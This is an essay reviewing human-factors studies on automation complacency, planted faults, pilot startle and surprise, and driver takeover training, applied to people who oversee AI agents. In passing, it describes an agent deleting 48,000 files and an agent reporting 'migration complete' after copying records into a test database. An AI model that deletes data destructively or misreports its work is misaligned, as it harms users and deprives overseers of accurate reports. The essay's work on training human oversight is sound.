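The simplest use of planted faults is to let people experience them before they start the real job. The best experiments on this come from a research group in Berlin. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system, with an automated assistant that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. This is closer to overseeing an AI agent than driving is, since the students had to look up readings and decide whether the assistant was right.

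Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students and analysed data from 23. All the students heard that the assistant could fail and that they should check it. It then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but for the other half it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter told this second group afterwards which faults they had detected.

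In the 100-minute test that followed, the assistant handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced silent failures in training. The students trained with silent failures also looked up more information while everything seemed normal, 19 items a minute compared with 14.

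That is a large effect, though each percentage is based on only about ten people. It also shows that a warning alone achieves little. When the assistant missed another fault, 22.2 percent of the warned group and 18.2 percent of the trained group overlooked it, so the difference had almost disappeared. The warned students had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training. Where the first silent failure can delete a company's records, it makes sense for people to learn this in a simulator.

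However, the students learned to distrust only the part of the assistant they had seen fail, which is sensible but left them exposed to other failures. At the end of the test, the assistant raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

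In *Misuse of automation*, the same group (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the effect lasts. They first taught 88 students to diagnose faults by hand. The students then worked with an assistant that diagnosed faults for them, and it gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the assistant gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without an early failure (20.4 percent) followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced an early failure (4.5 percent).

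Among the students who went through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure looked up 97.4 percent of the readings they needed for a full check, while the others looked up 92.0 percent. This difference did not shrink over the two hours, even as their trust in the assistant partly recovered. In the coding experiment, by contrast, the benefit of a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct task.

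Several things could explain the contrast. The students had seen a wrong diagnosis and later faced another, whereas the programmers had seen a failed check and later faced a fault that passed the checks. Seeing a check fail might encourage people to expect that faults will always raise an alarm. The students also knew which readings to compare, because they had spent hours learning to diagnose the system themselves, while the programmers had to invent a test for each new task. The rapid fading among the programmers may also be due to chance, given the small numbers.

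Looking at the right information did not always help the students. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading they needed. When the researchers asked what these readings had shown, most of the five seemed not to have taken them in. Counting how often an overseer opens the log would make such a person look careful, so it would be a better test to ask what the log showed.

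*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, gives a more pessimistic picture than these experiments. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. The Berlin experiments support the point about instructions, since warnings alone failed there. The findings on training are compatible if exposure to faults reduces such errors without eliminating them, and does so mainly for the kinds of fault people have met.

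### Planting faults in everyday work

An organisation can plant faults in real work as well as in training courses. Airport security already does this. Many countries require systems that project recorded images of weapons or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). A screener who reports one of these images learns at once that it was fictional. Supervisors also use the results to find screeners who need more training.

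The fictional images sometimes have noticeable faults, such as visual errors or an object shown where it could not be. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this could make the method less effective, because screeners might learn to spot the errors instead of the weapons.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls on a screen, and a tenth of the 250 real displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and after each of these showed the students where the T had been, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

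In a third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, the hit rate on real displays rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. The students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters either way before deciding that nothing was there, so they were not searching more thoroughly. But they looked first at letters that resembled the targets the researchers had planted most often.

This also explains the main weakness of the method. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. They still found clearly more of a target that made up half of the planted ones, and a little more of one that made up a fifth. Spreading planted faults over several types therefore helps people find each type, but less than planting only that type would.

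Planted faults need not match the real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues point to earlier work by Wolfe and others in which planting examples of guns and knives helped people detect different guns and knives. For AI agents, planting one case of work done in the wrong database might help an overseer notice other such mix-ups, but it probably would not help them notice an ignored refund. This is a serious limitation for general-purpose agents, which can fail in an open-ended range of ways, and the spacecraft experiments suggest the same limitation.

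The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts also increased false alarms. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, false alarms stayed at around 1 or 2 percent. But their task gave people little chance to raise a false alarm, because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it. An odd line in an agent's log is often ambiguous, so planted faults would probably make overseers stop sound work more often.

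Organisations also have to weigh planted cases against other uses of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Planted cases may still help, but a second reviewer may be the better choice where an organisation can afford one.

Feedback on the planted cases may matter less than their number. In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether the students needed feedback, and concluded that planted targets work by making targets seem more common. But when overseers of AI agents catch a planted fault, they still need to be told immediately that it was planted, or they will start to repair something that isn't broken.

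Planting a fault is also riskier in an agent's work than in an airport X-ray, where the planted bomb exists only in the image. If the overseer missed a planted error in a database command, the command could delete real records. To prevent this, the system would have to show the command without being able to run it, or use a copy of the data for the exercise.

Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults to find out what people miss, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The same materials could be used in a training trial. Half of the overseers would meet planted faults during several weeks of ordinary work, and the other half would not. Researchers would then compare the two groups' hit rates and false alarm rates, using some types of fault the first group had practised on and some it had never seen.

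## Startle and surprise, and procedures for managing them

An overseer who notices a fault has usually just learned that the work was not going as they thought, and must now rethink the situation, perhaps while badly shaken. Research on pilots distinguishes two reactions that make this harder. Startle is the fast, involuntary stress reaction to a sudden, intense event, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the reaction to finding that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation.

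Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. People who know that a loud noise is coming may still jump, while an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a pilot without startling them. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) point out in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* that the absence of something can cause surprise but not startle. A missing backup can therefore surprise an overseer, but startling them would take something like a blaring alarm.

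Startle is also brief. According to Diarra and colleagues, muscles in the face react after about 14 milliseconds, and startle can impair complex movements for up to 10 seconds and thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person has explained the mismatch. Surprise also seems more common than startle in the cockpit, since an analysis of aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 that described surprise and 134 that described startle.

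### How a surprised person regains understanding, or doesn't

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier theories of surprise, stress and perception into one model. *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) then tests parts of it. The model centres on the "frame", the person's current understanding of the situation. People use a frame to connect separate observations and to work out what to expect and what to do. They build frames through experience and use whichever seems to fit.

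Applied to the engineer whose agent is moving a shop's customer records, the model runs like this:

1. The frame guides routine work. The engineer believes that the records are now in the live database, so the deletion of the old tables looks like the natural next step.
2. Something does not fit. The mismatch has to be large enough to register, because people easily miss faint signs of things they think unlikely. The name of the test database may scroll past several times before the engineer reacts to it.
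3. The engineer tries to explain the mismatch. They can decide that they misread the log, add a detail to the frame ("the live database must have an odd name") or replace the frame altogether. People tend to avoid replacing it, perhaps because that takes the most effort.
4. Stress interferes. Startle raises stress at once, and surprise can raise it when people realise that they no longer know how to cope. Attention then goes to whatever stands out instead of what matters for the goal, and people can keep less in mind. They also prefer familiar, simple solutions, even when the facts in front of them show that these don't fit.
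5. The engineer finds a frame that fits, or fails to. If they find one, puzzling details fall into place and the right response may be obvious. If they don't, they deal with one thing at a time as it appears, with no overall plan.

The model leaves open how much of the trouble comes from stress and how much from having the wrong frame. Landman found that a wrong frame can be enough. In a simulator and in a real aircraft, non-pilots got misleading cues about how far the aircraft was tilted, then had to level it using the instrument that shows the horizon. Some steered the wrong way, but they did so too quickly for overwhelming startle and surprise to be the explanation. They had misread a working instrument because they already expected it to show something else. A calm overseer could misread a log in the same way.

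### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings lost much of their lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

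An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can both startle and surprise a crew, as Inside Science notes in an article on the model. The crew in this accident began with the frame of a routine flight on autopilot and apparently never switched to the correct frame of a stalled aircraft. This interpretation was made afterwards, and nobody measured the pilots' stress. A single accident also cannot show whether startle, surprise or something else contributed most.

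In their final report, the French investigators also criticised how crews trained. In a passage Landman quotes, they called the usual exercises "repetitive, well known to crews". Pilots who always know which emergency is coming can practise the response, but they don't practise working out which response they need. Landman therefore recommends more varied and less predictable practice.

### The same stall with and without warning

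In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues measured how much surprise affects pilots' performance of a procedure they have only just practised. Twenty airline pilots were briefed on stall recovery and then practised eight recoveries in a simulator, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half of them faced the expected stall first.

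The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would come when they crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers. While the pilot was looking down, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

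The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | When surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before correcting a tilt | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down firmly enough to end the stall and avoid another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

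The 20 pilots departed from the procedure 34 times out of a possible 80 when they expected the stall and 60 times when they did not. Fourteen did worse when surprised, and none did better. They took 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised, rather than 2.0, though some of the delay must be because they had looked away. All still recovered without a dramatic loss of height.

On the pilots' own ten-point ratings, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety rose only slightly, which could have been due to chance, and heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute both times. This fits the idea that a wrong frame can disrupt performance without much extra stress, although a moderate difference in anxiety could easily go undetected in a group of 20.

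The pilots were far from perfect even when they knew what to expect. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the short practice session did not make the pilots proficient, and that fuller training might have protected them against surprise. The results may be more worrying for overseers who attended a course once and never practised to proficiency.

### How much startle slows thinking

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), twenty-six professional pilots flew eight simulated flights, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning. During each flight, they heard a series of numbers and had to press a button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even. Slower answers suggested the pilot had less attention to spare. Afterwards,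 the pilots rated how much the event had startled and surprised them.

Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the five-point startle scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and between flights. Surprise was not linked to response speed, and neither reaction was linked to the number of correct answers.

When the researchers compared whole flights, though, pilots did not reliably answer more slowly on the more startling ones. The pilot's task seems to have mattered more. An engine failure, which required work with the controls, slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, on top of any effect of startle. The lightning strike was very startling but required no action, and its effect soon passed.

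Answers tended to be slower on the more surprising flights, with a correlation of 0.72. However, there were only eight flights, and the more surprising ones also tended to be more startling and may have differed in other ways, so the correlation does not show that surprise slowed the answers.

The startle effect is real but small. If it grows evenly along the scale, an extremely startled pilot responds about a fifth of a second (4 × 49 milliseconds) later than one who was not startled at all. That delay could matter to a pilot correcting an aircraft that is pitching up, but it would make no noticeable difference to an overseer who needs a minute or two to read a log. Real emergencies probably startle people more than simulated ones, so the true effect may be larger. But the stall experiment suggests that doing the wrong thing is more dangerous than responding slightly late.

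### URP, ROC and COOL

Airlines and researchers have tried to help pilots with short procedures that they can remember under stress. *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes one that NLR developed with the airline KLM. The procedure borrows the words "Unload, Roll, Power" (URP) from KLM's drill for regaining control of an aircraft, on the idea that a startled pilot is in a "mental upset". NLR suggests that airlines without this drill call the same three steps "Relax, Observe, Confirm" (ROC). Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) designed a similar procedure called COOL, which they describe in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*.

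| Purpose | URP or ROC | COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce stress | Unload/Relax: push back into the seat, breathe in deeply and out slowly, tense and relax the muscles, ask how the other pilot is | Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, notice how hard you are pushing or pulling the controls |
| Gather facts | Roll/Observe: say aloud what you see, hear, feel and smell before trying to explain it | Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing |
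| Make sense of them | Power/Confirm: think ahead about threats, and ask whether information is missing or contradictory and whether your assumptions are right | Outline: say what does and doesn't make sense, and name the cause or at least the problem |
| Act | Continue with the airline's usual way of making decisions | Lead: state a plan and carry it out |

NLR includes the physical steps to give frightened people something harmless to do when they badly want to act. Simply telling them to take their time would ask them to do nothing. Pilots address their colleague by name because people often notice their own name even when their attention is fixed elsewhere.

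In an emergency, pilots must get the flight path under control and deal with any immediate danger to themselves before they start any of these procedures.

### What happened when pilots used them

NLR tested URP with 44 volunteer pilots from KLM (the report's summary says forty). They spent an hour and a half in a classroom and then practised in a simulator with an instructor. Nineteen had usable results from both before and after the training. In the first test, 8 of the 19 called out what they observed before interpreting it, and in the last test 16 did. This was the only statistically significant improvement NLR found.

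The trial shows that pilots can learn to do what the course teaches, but not that they handle emergencies better as a result. It had no untrained comparison group, and the tests before and after used different emergencies. Most exercises also stopped before the pilots had finished making their decisions. Pilots began to use the physical steps less during the session. Among those whom the instructors could observe, the share who used the breathing technique fell from 71 percent after the classroom lesson to 50 percent in the final test.

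The COOL experiment is stronger, because it compared 12 pilots who learned the procedure with 12 who did not. Both groups attended a briefing on startle and surprise and practised the same emergencies. All the pilots then faced four new problems in a simulated light aircraft: wing flaps that extended on one side only, heavy cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall alarm, and an unreliable airspeed reading.

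| Average share of criteria met | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Finding the cause | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions, such as allowing more room for the landing | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The trained pilots made better decisions. For instance, after the cargo slid back, 5 of the 11 trained pilots whose flights allowed the comparison flew higher than usual for safety, compared with 1 of 11 untrained pilots. One untrained pilot extended the flaps fully and lost control.

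But the trained pilots also flew worse in the first moments. The researchers had stressed that flying came first, and the pilots had agreed, yet some began the procedure too soon. When the cargo moved, five of the eight trained pilots with usable recordings started calling out readings before they had brought the nose back under control. One took a deep breath and described the rising nose while the aircraft was stalling. The recordings show little of this in the other emergencies, so having a procedure in mind may also have distracted the pilots. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as an explicit first step.

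The procedure did not help pilots find the cause, which is surprising because reframing was one of its main aims. The two groups had identical scores on all four problems. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. Three trained pilots said they did not know what was wrong, and the other 21 blamed the elevator or the trim. COOL may therefore help people make cautious decisions even when they don't understand the problem. That is useful, but an overseer who has followed such a procedure should not assume their diagnosis is correct.

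Each group had only 12 pilots, so the sizes of the benefit and the drawback are uncertain. The trained group also knew that the researchers were testing the procedure, which may have made them too eager to use it. They took the test right after learning the procedure, so the experiment does not show how much they would remember months later.

### Approval is not the same as improvement

Pilots like these procedures. Those trained in COOL typically rated its usefulness at 4 out of 5. They also rated their anxiety and mental effort slightly higher than the untrained group did, but these differences could be due to chance. The KLM volunteers gave their training an average of 8.3 out of 10, and 28 of the 44 said they would use the technique in future.

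Two months later, only 18 of them answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of these had since experienced a startling or surprising event, but just one had used URP to control their emotions during it. The others could not say why they had not used it. Seven respondents had used URP in other circumstances and found it calming.

Pilots may use a procedure more once their whole airline adopts it. Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) studied a major European airline that had taught a method called "Reset" since 2018. Pilots announce a reset, push back into their seats, breathe, tense and relax their muscles, and check on their colleague. Of the 239 pilots who answered a survey, 39 percent had used the method in a real event and 87 percent felt better prepared. These figures may be too high, since pilots who liked the method may have been more willing to respond.

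In interviews with ten of the airline's pilots, the main obstacle to using the method was the urge to act immediately. Some also found it hard to admit that they were shaken, in what one called "a bit of a tough-guy culture". Blundell and colleagues describe a paradox in which the people who most need the method find it hardest to begin because they are under the most stress.

No pilot reported harm from using Reset, whereas the COOL experiment measured poorer flying. The airline tells its pilots to stabilise the aircraft first, which may avoid the problem. Pilots may also not notice that a procedure has delayed them, and a survey could not detect delays they hadn't noticed.

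In another procedure, proposed by an airline, pilots slowly turn their head from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Landman found that very few pilots used it in the simulator exercise that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. The airline had explained and practised it less thoroughly than the researchers did COOL, so the training may account for these results more than the method does.

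### When an agent has just deleted files

All of these trials involved pilots, but when an agent deletes the files of someone at a desk, there is usually no bang or violent movement, and nobody's life is at risk. The first sign may be a line in a log or an empty folder, so startle is likely to be weak unless the person learns of it from a loud alert or a phone call at night.

An overseer of AI agents is just as likely to be surprised as a pilot. Surprise alone may be enough to cause trouble, since Landman, Groen and colleagues conclude in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can significantly affect what pilots do. The overseer may also have plenty of other reasons for stress, such as angry customers or fear for their job. Researchers still need to measure how strong this stress usually is, and could use the same heart and skin sensors that the pilots wore in the stall experiment.

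For overseers, the equivalent of flying first is holding the agent first. An overseer who breathes deeply while the agent is still running would repeat the mistake of the pilots who started COOL too soon. The agent that deleted 48,000 files would have removed about 1,900 more during one four-second breath. Once the agent has stopped, spending half a minute calming down and looking around usually does no harm.

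The observation step probably transfers best. In the shop, before deciding what had gone wrong or asking the agent to repair it, the engineer would write down that eleven tables are gone, nine remain, the agent has stopped and the copies are in a database with "test" in its name. Much of what an overseer reads is the agent's own account of its work, such as "migration complete", which is already an interpretation. To collect facts, the engineer has to look at the databases directly.

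The breathing and muscle exercises are harder to judge. The COOL experiment tested all four steps together, so it cannot show which helped. If desk work causes little startle, these exercises may add little. One of the pilots Blundell and colleagues interviewed thought Reset was perhaps "overkill" for surprise alone. Still, there is little harm in doing the exercises once the agent has stopped.

The steps that the airline's pilots valued most were breathing and checking on a colleague. One pilot learned only by asking that his colleague was badly startled and was blaming himself. Many overseers work alone. They could call someone before they start restoring files, but they would first have to explain what the agent had been doing.

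## Checking the situation before acting: checklists and rehearsal

An overseer must find out what the agent has been doing before explaining it to a colleague. Drivers who take over from an automated car often act without checking the traffic around them. Their hands and feet can reach the controls within a second or two, but checking the next lane takes longer. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, most of the drivers who crashed hit a faster car in the next lane.

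Takeover requests can encourage drivers to act before checking the situation. *Rebuilding Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Take-Over Requests in Level 3 Automated Cars* (White, Large and colleagues, 2019) points out that these requests typically tell drivers to take control without giving them a chance to work out what is going on. Measuring takeover time adds to the problem, because a driver who grabs the wheel without looking scores better than one who checks the mirrors first.

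But checking takes time, and some pilots who used the COOL procedure flew worse because they started it too soon. Training people to check is therefore worthwhile only if they still have enough time to act afterwards.

### What a week of practice taught

White and colleagues had 49 experienced drivers make a 30-minute simulated commute daily from Monday to Friday. The car drove itself for a long stretch, during which the drivers could do whatever they liked. For 25 of them, the takeover request included a prompt to check for hazards before taking control. The others received the usual instruction to take control.

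On the fourth day, the car issued an unexpected emergency takeover request. The prompted drivers checked their mirrors significantly more often during the handover, but the groups did not differ measurably in how well they controlled the car afterwards or in how often they drove unsafely.

An agent that fails silently cannot send such a prompt, so its overseer has to remember to check.

Practice alone may not build the habit of checking the situation before acting. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020), the drivers at first swerved and varied their speed a lot in the ten seconds after taking over. This improved with experience over the week, but they also put less effort into finding out what was around them and stayed absorbed in their own activities for longer each day.

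The researchers suspect that drivers skip the mirrors out of complacency or a preference for the least effort. Ordinary commutes would encourage both, since a driver who doesn't check the mirrors usually comes to no harm.

### The CHAT lesson

Shaw and colleagues then designed a lesson to teach drivers to check first. Its core is a procedure called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover":

1. Check yourself, then look for hazards, in all the mirrors and in the blind spot.
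2. Assess your position, the road, the situation and your next step.
3. Take over the controls.

The lesson was a 15-minute slide presentation with recorded narration. The first half explained what a Level 3 car can and can't do and what the driver remains responsible for. The second half introduced CHAT, then showed a road from above. Drivers had to imagine getting a takeover request in one of the cars and work out what they would check. The narrator then pointed out the vehicles in front, behind and in the blind spot.

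A comparison group spent the same 15 minutes reading a printed manual adapted from one for a real car. Everybody then had a short practice drive that included a takeover. After the researchers excluded a participant who had been playing around with the simulator, 11 drivers remained in the CHAT group and 13 in the manual group.

In the test, the car drove itself along a dual carriageway for about ten minutes while the drivers read or used their phones and laptops. It then gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown to manual driving. During the 60 seconds, another car followed very close behind, clearly visible in the mirrors.

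| Average, unless stated otherwise | CHAT lesson | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks while the car drove itself | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the request and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the request to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time until the driver finally left the other activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who saw the car behind them | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

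These are large differences for a 15-minute lesson. Part of the gap in the time to first look may be because five of the 11 CHAT drivers, but only three of the 13 in the manual group, were not busy with anything else when the request came. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if these eight drivers had looked up instantly, the busy drivers would have averaged about 13 seconds after the CHAT lesson (7.3 × 11 / 6) and 28 seconds after the manual (21.3 × 13 / 10).

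However, the CHAT group did not drive measurably better after taking over. The two groups were similar in how smoothly they steered and changed speed, how well they stayed in position in their lane and how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues note that the lesson did not teach car-handling skills. The test also gave drivers little chance to benefit from what they had seen, because the car behind them dropped back as soon as they took control. If that car had moved into the next lane instead, a driver who noticed it might have avoided a crash.

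CHAT drivers waited 4.3 seconds between their last mirror check and the start of the lane change, while the others waited 2.2 seconds. The researchers regard the longer wait as a sign of caution. But it also means that the CHAT drivers were acting on older information, and a car in the next lane can move a long way in 4 seconds. The CHAT drivers made more mirror checks during the lane change itself, which may have made up for this.

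The experiment compared a whole lesson with a manual, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the three-step procedure. It also gave drivers far more time than an emergency would. The average CHAT driver first looked up after 7.3 seconds, longer than the 7 seconds that other experiments commonly allow. Drivers would probably have looked up sooner under pressure, but the test doesn't show whether they could finish the checklist in a few seconds.

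### Rehearsing with six or ten seconds to spare

A more recent experiment used much shorter warnings and separated instruction from practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers in China. (This is a different team from the one that sorted the 695 AI incidents.) The drivers had held a licence for no more than a year, had driven less than 5,000 kilometres in that time and had never used driver assistance systems. The researchers divided them into three groups of 16:

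- The baseline group learned only how to operate the system.
- The instruction group also discussed real crashes, and learned about the limits of Level 3 cars, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility.
- The rehearsal group received the same instruction and then practised four takeovers in the simulator. After each one, they heard how quickly and accurately they had responded.

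Drivers rehearsed a three-step procedure. First, they stopped their other task and scanned the key areas around the car. Next, they took control with the wheel, a pedal or a button. Finally, they watched how the traffic developed and chose whether to brake, accelerate or change lanes.

Each driver then faced four takeovers, caused by roadworks or thick fog. A voice announced what was ahead, and drivers had either 6 or 10 seconds to take over. Until then, they were using a screen beside the wheel to do either arithmetic, which they could pause at any time, or a memory task that kept presenting new numbers at a pace they couldn't control.

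Compared with the baseline group, drivers switched off the automation 0.85 seconds faster after instruction alone and 0.82 seconds faster after instruction plus rehearsal. The benefit did not differ detectably between the two warning times or the two tasks.

Rehearsal did not make drivers respond faster than instruction alone. But the rehearsed drivers had practised scanning before they touched the controls, and they were not detectably slower either. This is encouraging for takeovers with a few seconds' warning, because it suggests that people can practise a short check without reacting more slowly.

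The clearest benefit of rehearsal was that takeovers felt easier. Rehearsed drivers rated their workload 2.4 points lower than the baseline group did and 1.6 points lower than the instruction group did, on a scale from 0 to 20. Their heart rate also rose 0.7 beats per minute less than the baseline group's, a difference too small to matter much.

The evidence that rehearsal improves steering is weaker. On average, rehearsed drivers stayed 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group, with a margin of error from 1 to 23 centimetres. Wang and colleagues describe this as smoother control, although a driver can stay near the centre and still steer jerkily. They also conclude that rehearsal beat instruction alone on this measure, but they found no significant difference between those two groups. They analysed nearly twenty outcomes, so this one weak result could easily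 be due to chance.

### What else could explain the faster takeovers

Before the takeovers, the instruction group spent 14.6 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the baseline group, and the rehearsal group spent 22.8 points less. The trained drivers may have reacted faster partly because they were already watching the road when the request came.

The rehearsal group also completed fewer arithmetic problems than either of the other groups. This is a drawback because the main attraction of a Level 3 car is that people can do something else while it drives. An overseer who learns to watch an agent more closely would also get less of their own work done. To test whether training speeds up the switch from the screen to driving, researchers could issue each takeover request only once the driver is looking at the screen.

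Some of the benefits could also come from extra time in the simulator or extra attention from the experimenter. The rehearsal group received everything the instruction group did and then practised, so it presumably trained for longer, while the baseline group received much less than either. A fairer comparison would give the instruction group four ordinary drives without takeovers.

The claim that rehearsal made drivers look more widely around the road needs checking too. The researchers measured the area over which drivers' gaze moved, and report three differences for the arithmetic task:

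| Comparison | Reported difference in scanning area |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal minus instruction | 0.21 |
| Instruction minus baseline | 0.19 |
| Rehearsal minus baseline | 0.10 |

The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.40. Swapping the groups doesn't help, because none of the three numbers is the sum of the other two, so at least one must be wrong. With the memory task, the groups did not differ significantly. The rehearsed drivers looked at their mirrors more, but only for an extra 0.3 percent of the time.

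Trust in the car was about the same in all three groups. The researchers conclude that the training worked by improving skills, without making drivers more suspicious of the car. That is plausible, but with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

A voice also announced every takeover and its cause, so the results say little about silent failures.

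### Faster without watching more

An older French experiment suggests that people can learn to take over faster without watching the road more. In *Conduite complètement automatisée*, a doctoral thesis on fully automated driving, Payre (2015) gave 113 drivers either simple or elaborate training. Drivers in the simple training spent a few minutes in the simulator, switching the automation on and taking control back once. Those in the elaborate training first read about how the system worked and its limits, answered questions about the text and watched a short video of a takeover. They then practised more situations, including one in which leaves covered the lane markings and the car began to weave.

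About half of the drivers in each group had a paper puzzle to solve during the test drive. After ten uneventful minutes at 110 km/h, an alarm sounded and a voice announced a system failure. A second failure came later, in a traffic jam at about 50 km/h.

| Takeover time | Simple training | Elaborate training |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, average | 5.01 s | 4.10 s |
| First failure, slowest driver | 10.9 s | 7.2 s |
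| Second failure, average | 3.22 s | 2.85 s |

Elaborate training also seems to have helped the slowest drivers. The standard deviation at the first failure fell from 1.98 to 1.28 seconds, so the trained drivers were more consistent as well as faster. The slowest driver in a group could be a fluke, but the narrower spread also suggests that training helped the slower drivers.

Among the drivers solving puzzles, those with elaborate training looked up at the road an average of 22 times in the ten minutes before the first failure, compared with 50 times for those with simple training. Yet the drivers with elaborate training took over faster, in 4.37 seconds compared with 5.58. Extra watching therefore can't explain their faster response, though it might in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

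Payre regards the fewer glances by drivers with elaborate training as a sign of appropriate trust, since some drivers with simple training had looked up more than a hundred times. That makes sense when an alarm sounds for every failure. But the drivers with elaborate training looked up 22 times in ten minutes, or once every 27 seconds, compared with once every 12 seconds for the other group. If the car had drifted out of its lane without an alarm, they might have noticed later than the drivers with simple training.

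Drivers responded faster to the second failure than to the first, but in the next 30 seconds they pressed or hovered over the pedals 4.4 times on average, up from 2.1. Payre counts this as less precise control. Some of the extra pedal use was probably necessary, because drivers now had to adjust their speed to cars ahead. The comparison between groups is more informative, since both faced the same traffic. Drivers with elaborate training used the pedals 3.7 times on average, and the others 5.0 times.

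Payre, Cestac and colleagues (2017) report in the abstract of their journal article on this experiment, *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, that the elaborate group used the pedals less in the second failure than in the first. This is hard to reconcile with the figures in the thesis, so the pedal results need more caution than the takeover times.

The thesis also shows that a little more practice is not always enough. In an earlier experiment with 69 drivers, one group simply practised more than the other. That group responded to an emergency in 4.09 seconds on average, compared with 4.43 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Fully automated driving* (2016), the journal article on that experiment, recommends also teaching drivers how the system works. The later training did this and produced a clear improvement,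 but it also changed the practice, so the improvement may not be due to the explanation.

Reading a guide probably isn't enough to prepare people to take over. Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) compared written, video and interactive guides for using an automated car. Drivers who had used the interactive guide steered better during takeovers than those who had read the written one. When the automation was unreliable, they also watched the road more than either of the other groups.

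### When the phone rings during a takeover

All these drivers could start taking over as soon as the request came. But an overseer who has just begun to read an agent's log may be interrupted by a customer calling to ask why the website is down.

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) studied a very simplified version of this. Forty-five people watched videos of a car driving itself and pressed one of two buttons when they had to change its lane or speed. Beforehand, a signal showed either which kind of change was coming or only that one was coming. In half the trials, they then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before they could respond to the car.

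The more informative signal made people 50 milliseconds faster without an interruption and 37 milliseconds faster with one, so the interruption removed about a quarter of the benefit. This loss disappeared with practice within a session of 240 trials. It was also absent at the start, when the researchers had expected it to be greatest.

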